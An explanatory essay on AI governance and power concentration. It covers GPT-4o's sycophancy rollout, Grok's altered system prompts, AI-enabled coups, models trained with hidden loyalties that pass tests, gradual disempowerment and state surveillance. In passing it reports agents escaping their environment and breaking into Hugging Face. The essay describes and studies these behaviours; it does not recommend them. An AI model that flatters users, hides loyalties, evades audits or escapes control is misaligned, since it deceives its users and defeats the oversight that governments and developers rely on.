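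AI might also remove some of the need to simplify. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using language models to show institutions the human context that standard measures leave out. A hospital could have a model read every comment its patients write instead of averaging satisfaction scores. This would weaken Scott's premise about what a centre can see, but someone at the centre would still have to decide which information should count.

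### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025. On April 24, OpenAI began sending them a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked good on its own. Developers train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of those that score well. In one of the changes, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

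OpenAI nearly caught the fault before the launch. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Managers relied on the measured results. This is very close to what one would expect from Hayek and Scott. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish "this helped me" from "this pleased me", and the testers who noticed the difference had no statistics to support their impression.

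Users noticed quickly after the launch. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly broke the company's published rules for its models. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

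### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can train a model. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. Users on X noticed the odd replies within hours, and the replies stopped within about a day. A deliberate change by an employee is closer to abuse than to error, but it spread the same way an error would. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor its answers around the clock.

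Less than two months later, Grok failed again, this time after xAI itself had changed Grok's instructions. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI stopped its public text replies that afternoon while it removed the new instructions. In an apology on July 12, xAI blamed those instructions, which had been live for about 16 hours. They told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, so it copied extremist users.

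Publishing the prompts helped, because outsiders could read a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and could see xAI delete it. But neither review nor monitoring stopped the July change from reaching everyone. In both months, as with GPT-4o, people on the internet did much of the work of finding the fault, which they could do because the answers were bizarre and public. If a hospital's model started to underrate one symptom, each nurse would see only a few slightly odd decisions, and the public would not be able to compare them.

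### Silenced dissent and withheld evidence

When outsiders can't see a fault, the company's own staff have to get it corrected, and they work for the managers whose decision they are questioning. OpenAI's expert testers voiced doubts about GPT-4o, and the company later admitted it should have paid closer attention to them. If staff fear for their jobs, such doubts may never reach the people who make the decisions.

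Suppose a company fired a safety researcher for sharing information with an outside evaluator. The company might say the researcher leaked its secrets, while the researcher might reply that nobody could judge the model's safety without that information.

Outsiders couldn't tell who was right without seeing what the researcher had shared. AI companies have secrets worth guarding, and a safety employee can mishandle them. But the effect on other staff would depend on what they believed had happened. An engineer who thinks talking to an evaluator might end their career will probably keep quiet about vague worries like the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

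Companies also decide what evidence outsiders may see. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. People who found the new answers strange had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

A company may have better reasons than that for withholding evidence. A full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and details of its training could help rivals build dangerous systems sooner. But a company with something embarrassing to hide can give the same reasons, and readers can't judge whether they justify a gap in a report without knowing what is missing. An outside evaluator who saw the evidence could judge, but if access depends on the company's permission, the evaluator may lose it after an unwelcome finding. Parra-Orlandoni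 and colleagues suggest oversight bodies with the legal power to demand the evidence.

### How much is fast repair worth?

Central control makes a mistake much easier to correct once the company accepts that something is wrong. OpenAI reduced the flattery for hundreds of millions of people overnight, and none of them had to do anything. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model like this. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but each person who runs a copy has to hear about it, test it and install it, and some never will.

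One advantage of separately run copies is that a bad update doesn't automatically reach all of them. Suppose a central provider sends a faulty update to 1,000 hospitals that use its model, and takes four days to find and repair the fault. If each hospital ran its own copy, repair might take 30 days, but perhaps only 100 would have installed the update before hearing about the fault.

| Fault | Central provider | Separate copies |
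|---|---|---|
| Arrives in a new update | 1,000 hospitals × 4 days = 4,000 | 100 hospitals × 30 days = 3,000 |
| Already in the version everyone uses | 1,000 hospitals × 4 days = 4,000 | 1,000 hospitals × 30 days = 30,000 |

With these invented numbers, the two arrangements do about equally well against a bad update, but central repair is far better against an old flaw that someone has just discovered. A central provider could do better against bad updates by sending each update to 50 hospitals first. If it found the fault in the same four days, the total would be only 200 hospital-days.

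Being able to fix a fault quickly doesn't help if the company doesn't think it is a fault or has reason to keep it. If the stricter safeguard on Claude Fable 5 was a mistake, for example, Anthropic could undo it overnight, but the company had just negotiated the model's return with officials who cared much more about blocking dangerous requests than about allowing harmless ones.

Testing an update on a few users first also works only if the test measures the right thing. OpenAI had tested the new GPT-4o on a small group before releasing it to everyone, and launched it partly because the group liked it.

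## Could control of AI let a small group take power?

The people in charge of an AI system can also misuse it deliberately, and the most extreme misuse would be using it to take over a country. Until now, anyone trying to take over a country has needed many other people to cooperate. AI that could do those people's jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

### Why rulers have needed other people

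In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, and the German army would not fight them. The elected government fled, and one of the rebels' leaders, Wolfgang Kapp, declared himself chancellor. But senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the city. Kapp gave up after four days. Soldiers have also refused coup leaders' orders. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup, and the coup soon collapsed.

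This check often fails, since many dictators have found enough people to serve them. But they have to keep paying, persuading or frightening those people, any of whom may change sides. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which examines how civilians could lose control of a state that runs on AI, draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik's research into why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. It also uses Naunihal Singh's work on coups, which suggests that soldiers are more likely to obey whoever seems to be in control, so a few visible refusals can matter a great deal.

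AI systems have no relatives in the crowd and do not need wages. If a leader could run the ministries, the police and the power stations with AI, a strike like the one in 1920 would achieve little. This would also require large numbers of capable robots to guard streets and repair power lines. But the leader would only have to replace enough people that the rest could no longer stop the government by refusing to work.

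### Three ways AI could remove the check

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. In one, a head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A president who wants to arrest the opposition today has to find officers willing to do it, but with a loyal AI workforce, giving the order would be enough. Much of the preparation could happen in public, because replacing clerks and drone pilots with software looks like ordinary modernisation unless someone checks whose orders the software will follow.

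An AI model could also have secret loyalties, which the people who buy and use it do not know about. The head of an AI company, or a few people inside it, could train a model to behave normally in tests and everyday work but to serve them when it mattered. As AI systems do more of the work of building new ones, a model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to the models it helps build.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Someone with AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design could use it to gain influence over a government without already having loyal machines inside it. That person could be a company executive or an official who oversees the company's work.

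Developers could instead train AI to refuse as the KGB unit did. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's prohibit eroding civic participation. It tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, whom it would affect, or whether the user is a person or an AI agent. Such factors may matter. In a study it cites by Piedrahita and colleagues, eight models favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian ones when prompted in Mandarin.

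Even a model that refuses consistently is a weaker safeguard than a soldier who does, because whoever controls the model's training can remove its refusals. The leaders of the 1991 coup could not retrain the KGB unit overnight.

### From a hidden loyalty to a coup

In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues warn about, military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. This would take many steps, and different people could stop it at each one.

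| Step | Who could stop it |
|---|---|
| The head of an AI company has a hidden loyalty built into a new model | Colleagues, if no one person can change the training without others' approval |
| The model helps to build later models and passes the loyalty on | Outside auditors who can inspect both the models and the records of how the company trained them |
| The armed forces test the newest model, find nothing wrong and buy it | Buyers who insist on several independent suppliers |
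| Commanders let it run drones, robots and communications | Lawmakers who limit what AI may control, and commanders who keep human crews |
| The systems stop obeying the government and seize key sites | Units that do not use that AI, if they are strong enough |

The plot is easiest to stop in its first steps, but also hardest to notice then. When someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without permission in May 2025, users spotted the odd replies within hours. A model with a hidden loyalty to the plotters would give no odd replies until they needed it to. Grok's instructions were also ordinary text that anyone with access could read, whereas a loyalty trained into a model would be spread across billions of numbers.

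Auditors would probably need AI tools to help search for it. This could bring back the problem of shared errors, since a second tool adds little if it misses the same things as the first. If the company under suspicion also supplied the model inside the tools, the tools might report whatever the plotters wanted.

Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of computing helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a government keeps a second AI supplier, a manual command system and a way to shut down the first supplier's data centres. If one cloud company hosts the second supplier, carries the manual system's messages and owns the data centres, it can block all three. The government therefore has to make sure that no group of possible plotters controls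 a hitting set, the mathematical term for a set that includes at least one part of every recovery path.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The pseudonymous post appeared in November 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

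This estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. For someone who gives those two conditions together a 50% chance, the estimate contributes only about 11.5% to the total risk, and they would then add any risk they see in other cases. The alignment assumption increases the danger from people, because an AI army is more useful in a coup if it obeys its owner.

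Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus gives company leaders the lower figure mainly because their own government could see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly judges that consolidation, in which power gathers without a coup, is probably more plausible than a coup.

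The numbers rest heavily on personal judgement. The wide ranges from nonplus combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can make a forecaster's reasoning clearer, but small changes in the estimates for each part can greatly change the answer. If a route needs four steps and each has a 60% chance given the ones before, the route has a 13% chance. At 70% each, the chance is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step that has never happened has a 50% or a 70% chance.

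The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a range of 2 to 20% for a takeover by an AI company's chief executive. The 8% figure lies inside that range, but so would almost any moderate guess, and the two estimates may not assume the same conditions, so they are not independent measurements that confirm each other. They do show that some people who have studied the question closely think the risk is far too high to ignore.

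*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability if AI takes over AI research and greatly speeds it up. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, so their products are fairly interchangeable. But if progress became ten times faster, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth 30 months at the old pace.

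At that point, Cotra argues, no other AI might be good enough to defend against the leading company's. The police and the army would have to rely on that company's systems to protect them from those same systems. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra acknowledges that how plausible this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes.

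Cotra suggests two remedies, both of which need an outside body to check that companies comply. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would end exclusive access, but it conflicts with releasing dangerous models cautiously. For example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and this rule would have required Anthropic to put it on general sale.

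The other remedy would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train them to do otherwise. That should help against a rogue executive, but less against a head of government who can change the law or controls the people who interpret it, and nonplus thinks heads of government are the larger danger. One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, said it is much more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will then decide what their models are trained to value.

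### Losing power without a plot

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well today, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they stop functioning if they treat people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

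In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaces most workers, their income and bargaining power will shrink. A government that relies on taxes on AI companies' profits will also have less reason to care what its citizens want.

All of this can happen without any manager or minister intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a rival that decides faster by using AI. AI systems are also easier to copy than trained workers, and using them involves fewer taxes and regulations than employing people. Once students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills that profession requires, which makes switching to AI even more attractive.

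People might remain comfortable for a long time while this happened. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that goes to workers falls from 60% to 6%. Workers' total pay is unchanged, but the share of the economy they direct is a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich.

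Countries that live on oil revenue give a rough idea of what happens when a government does not need its people's labour. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive for at least some decades after citizens lose the bargaining power that their labour gives them. Norway's government still depends on Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, though, so they have not lost all of that power.

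A small group could also take power gradually. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which Americans keep voting and mostly choose whichever candidate offers them the most money. Because they are getting richer, they don't much mind that a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. This could happen without anyone breaking the law and without a single identifiable moment of takeover.

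*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a definition broad enough to cover both routes. It counts power concentration as extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that becomes entrenched and reinforces itself. Entrenchment would set such a regime apart from most past dictatorships, which were vulnerable to mutinies, strikes and quarrels over who should rule next.

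Public opposition might stop a small group from using AI to take power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people form opinions about a new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. They may also act on what they expect long before it happens. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and workers who believe AI will replace them may strike or vote for restrictions while they still have jobs.

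Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which would weaken attempts to protect human workers by law. Jedlička is right that this leaves out how the companies' opponents would respond. Timing matters because a strike is most powerful before AI can do the strikers' work, but at that point the danger still looks remote to many of them. Jedlička does not predict a good outcome either, and argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

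### What governments already do with AI

Governments have been using less advanced AI to watch and punish people for years. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in six countries, from conception to current use. It rated a system as more centralised if the executive had more control over it and it drew on more sources of data. By this standard, a police system in China and another in Russia were the most centralised, and an American camera network was the least.

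China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) monitors people in Xinjiang, particularly the Uyghur minority. It combines biometric, medical, location and communications data with records of electricity use, water use and second-hand car sales. Centralisation made this possible, because one authority could take information that people had given to other offices for other purposes. The methods for choosing whom to detain were much cruder than the surveillance. They used simple rules, and some warning signs were as arbitrary as a change in facial expression.

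Sfera, Moscow's facial recognition system, was presented to the public as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022 it had helped police detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data would not have protected them, because its limits do not apply to law enforcement or the security services.

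In both countries, few institutions had the power to object. When the police ask a hospital clerk for the names of injured protesters, the clerk can refuse, stall or warn a journalist. The clerk has no chance to do this if the police can search the hospital's records themselves.

Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras operates in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses, residents' associations and police forces run their own cameras and own the data. Sania and colleagues found that this divided ownership helped officials to avoid oversight, although it might be expected to protect people. Federal agencies could get around state laws that restricted data sharing through informal arrangements with local users. Users had to record a reason for each search, but many of the reasons were too vague to audit, and the company could not detect abuse by its customers.

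The divided ownership also makes the network hard to shut down, because no single body can decide to do it. By contrast, Amsterdam developed its own tool for detecting welfare fraud, SlimmeCheck, and dropped it after the city's tests showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. It was the only one of the six systems that officials had formally dismantled. Central ownership helped there because the city also published its results and let outsiders evaluate the tool.

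The comparison doesn't establish whether central or fragmented systems are worse. Sania and colleagues chose six cases with enough public information in English, and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, not those that prevent them. The evidence about the American network mainly concerns weak oversight, which is less serious than arresting protesters before they protest. But the cases show that AI-enabled repression doesn't require superintelligence, or even a frontier model.

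Human checks may also become a formality before AI replaces anyone. The Israeli military said its analysts reviewed the people its Lavender system identified as targets in Gaza. Investigative reporting found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was male. The analysts could still refuse in principle, but they had neither the time nor the information to judge when they should.

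### Why it might not happen

Power is still spread widely. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Anyone who tried to take control would face courts, rival companies, state governments and foreign powers, many of which would have powerful AI of their own. This objection is most convincing if progress stays gradual, because rivals have time to notice and respond. It is weaker if the person seeking control is an elected leader who already commands the army and can bring rivals under control one at a time.

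A government's own power is a better defence against a company acting alone. When the US Commerce Department sent its order in June 2026, Anthropic took its two best models offline in under five hours. That is strong evidence for nonplus's view that a company would struggle to overcome its government. But the order concerned models Anthropic had already released. Cotra warns that a company could keep its most advanced AI to itself, and officials can't withdraw a model they don't know about. Every power that lets a government stop a company also makes the government more dangerous if its own leader tries to seize control.

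AI progress may also run into bottlenecks that stop anyone from pulling far ahead. If half the time needed to develop a new model goes on experiments that better AI cannot speed up, then making all the other work ten times faster speeds up overall progress only 1.8 times. A three-month lead would then equal about five and a half months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 30. AI might find ways to learn more from each experiment, so the limit is uncertain. Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so data centre owners could cut off a tenant they believed was planning a coup. Besides designs, weapons need factories and materials, which are hard to hide, though a cyberattack needs neither.

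Other researchers think the debate focuses on the wrong danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. On this view, people who tried to seize power with such a system would soon lose control of it. The 23% estimate assumes that someone solves alignment, which on this view would probably never happen.

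Davidson and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups and AI takeover comparable in importance but think that coups get much less attention. They point out that the two scenarios are similar, since in both superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about 80,000 Hours' work on the subject, reports complaints from critics that the distinction may not be very useful. They argue that most takeovers would probably involve both ambitious people and ambitious AI, so it might be impossible to tell at the time which was in charge, and that most of the future's value might be lost either way.

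Some precautions work against both dangers. For example, careful records of how a company trained a model could help auditors find a hidden loyalty, whether a person put it there or it arose by accident. Decisions about competition are harder. If several companies stay level, none can easily overpower the rest, but Cotra notes that a closer race also leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

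## Would one AI project be safer than several?

A single AI project would face no pressure from rivals to rush, but it would also have no rival strong enough to stop it. People who want governments to merge the leading developers, or close all but one, think rushing is the greater danger. The choice would matter most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

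### The case for a single project

Companies that race each other have less time to make their models safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which no company can slow down alone without falling behind, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. A developer with no competitors could add three months of testing without losing customers to a rival.

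A merger would also leave fewer places to steal a model from. Thieves need only one frontier model, so they can pick the developer with the weakest defences. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing a model in a given year, there is about a 23% chance that at least one does. A single project would then be less likely to lose a model even if its own risk were four times as high as each developer's, at 20%.

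A single AI project could also stop all frontier work at once. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but its competitors were free to carry on.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose five projects have each built a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. The most optimistic project decides for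 everyone, so this can happen even if none of the five is reckless.

A single project would reduce the risk to 10%, but a vote among the five projects would reduce it much further. The table also shows the chance of the opposite mistake, assuming each project has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

| Who decides | Harmful model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 10% |
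| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The curse is therefore a better argument for deciding jointly than for having only one developer. But these figures hold only if the five projects err independently. If they use similar tests with the same blind spots, the risk under every arrangement moves towards 10%, and both the added danger of having five projects and the benefit of a vote shrink.

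Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) makes a broader case for central control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, ordinary policing would not have prevented disaster. Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would need far stronger policing and global governance, but acknowledges that a tyrant could also use these powers.

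If some possible AI systems would be catastrophic to build, having more projects may raise the chance that someone builds one. But the number of risky models matters more than the number of organisations, and a single project that tried five risky designs would take that chance five times. Merging the American companies also would not stop a Chinese developer from trying risky designs.

### National and international proposals

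The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal for a national project. Its 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multi-year contracts for leading AI and cloud companies and priority access to supplies. These contracts would not by themselves merge the companies, and the recommendation left open who would control the finished system. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for nationalisation because a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs.

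*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the Manhattan Project had no existing customers when it began. A government that took over AI development now would also take over services that hospitals and businesses use every day, and would have to decide who could keep using them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that an international AGI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. This would happen if AI progress became so fast that whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else. The paper therefore recommends that a coalition of democratic governments run the project, so that if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition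 would respect their sovereignty, since otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project.

The coalition would fix each country's share of the votes in advance. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, possibly including digital ones. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim such a project would be desirable overall.

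The coalition's rules would also expire after a set number of years, like the first rules of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreements of 1964 with permanent ones in 1973. But the country that hosted an AGI project might be able to use AGI to force the other members to keep the original rules, which no member of Intelsat could do with satellites.

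### What would a merger change?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how a merger would affect racing among Western projects, racing with China, concentration of power, and security against theft. Hadshar and Davidson mostly use "Western" to mean American.

A single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have reason to expose each other's faults, publish safety research and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

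Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Improvements in safety practices may not outweigh that pressure if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

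Combining American AI projects into one could either increase or reduce racing with China. A bigger American lead would give the United States more time to slow down near the end of the race, so speeding up now could reduce racing later. Merging the five leading companies would also pool their computing power, which was about three and a half times what OpenAI used alone, according to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

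But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy or lost innovation could slow the merged American project. China might also try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off the American supply of chips. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause development, even with a long lead. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race.

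They think a merger would probably concentrate power, though again they are unsure how much. Few people outside the project would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, which would make a coup easier. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the hospital might get a worse model or wait longer for a good one. A president can supervise one project much more closely than five, so the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Good rules could limit all of these effects, and a merger would make less difference if one company was going to dominate anyway.

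It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure against theft. It would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best security, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

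### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against it

Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the other dangers. They had seen no plan with checks that would clearly survive after the project became powerful. But they call the overall question very unclear, and say nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects.

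They list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure several companies well enough, or to regulate the race between them. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger, in which case the American lead would grow. Someone might also design a single project that reliably shared its models and resisted a coup.

In the essay, last updated in March 2025, they thought it fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing. But by early December 2026 none of the three main proposals in Congress to control frontier models had become law, which makes keeping several companies look riskier. On the other hand, the export order of June 2026 suggests that a government can stop a company without owning it.

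Some supporters of a merger argue that a single project is inevitable because training costs so much. Hadshar and Davidson answer that high costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one. If training AGI costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion, two companies can split the market equally and each make a profit. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) also disputes the assumption that one company will develop AGI, even if progress is rapid.

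### How much does the risk from misaligned AI matter?

The main objection to Hadshar and Davidson is that they give too little weight to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. If AI escapes human control, it hardly matters who was supposed to control it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and had not modelled how this risk trades off against the danger of concentrated power.

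A simple model shows how much the weight matters. Let *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if there are several projects. Suppose that if AI obeys its makers, the chance that a small group permanently seizes power is 5% with several projects and 10% with one. The total risk with several projects is then *m* + (1 − *m*) × 5%. These figures are illustrative, and adding the two risks assumes that both outcomes are equally bad.

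| Misalignment risk with several projects | Total risk, several projects | One project that cuts misalignment risk by a fifth | One project that raises it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 19.9% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 28.0% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 59.5% |

If one project cuts the misalignment risk by a fifth, it is the better choice when that risk is above about 22%. If it halves the risk, it is better above 10%, close to the figure Hadshar and Davidson gave. So anyone who thinks misalignment is very likely has good reason to reject their conclusion, provided that a merger would make AI safer.

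The last column shows why that condition is so important. If a merger intensifies the race with China and so raises the misalignment risk, several projects are better in every row, and the gap widens as the risk grows. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce this risk little, if at all, so their conclusion depends on that judgement as well as on the low weight. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should want a single project only if it would use its freedom from competition to slow down, and a government project founded to beat China probably wouldn't.

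### Keeping a single project within limits

A government could try to get the safety benefits of one project without giving it all the power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest one design in which the project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid the project from making money, lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

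The hospital would then have several sellers to choose from, but they would all depend on the same project for their next model. The project would have no rivals to take its customers if it stopped sharing its models, so only a rule would make it keep sharing them. Officials could change that rule, and the project might have enough influence over them to get them to do so.

Giving the companies the trained parameters would better protect their access, because they could keep running the models they had even if the project stopped cooperating. But the project could still withhold its next model, and each company with a copy would be another place from which a model could be stolen.

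Hadshar and Davidson propose a similar rule for keeping several projects close together. The leader would have to sell its rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods. If the leader's grew tenfold each year, its rivals would never be more than about a year behind. The rivals would have a strong incentive to notice if the leader stopped complying, but a government would still have to enforce the rule.

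### Open global investment

In 2025 Bostrom proposed a different compromise, the open global investment model. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host country's government, with stronger corporate governance than companies have now. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom argues this would include more of the world than a national project and be easier to set up than a new international organisation, because it relies on existing company and property law.

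Bostrom's model distributes profits more reliably than it distributes power. Someone who can't afford shares gets nothing from them, and small shareholders seldom have much say in what a company does. The host government could also seize the company or rewrite its shareholders' rights. The model therefore includes measures to make seizure less likely, and could also include international agreements.

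Governments normally have reason to respect the rights of foreign shareholders, because they want foreigners to keep investing. If AGI made the host country rich and powerful enough to do without foreign money, that reason would weaken just as the shares became most valuable. Foreign shareholders would then need their own governments to be able to retaliate in some other way, such as by withholding chipmaking equipment.

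### Coordinated pacing

Under coordinated pacing, the companies stay separate but slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed this for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced Amodei that similarly misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. Slowing down would give researchers time to study current models, which are capable enough to show what can go wrong.

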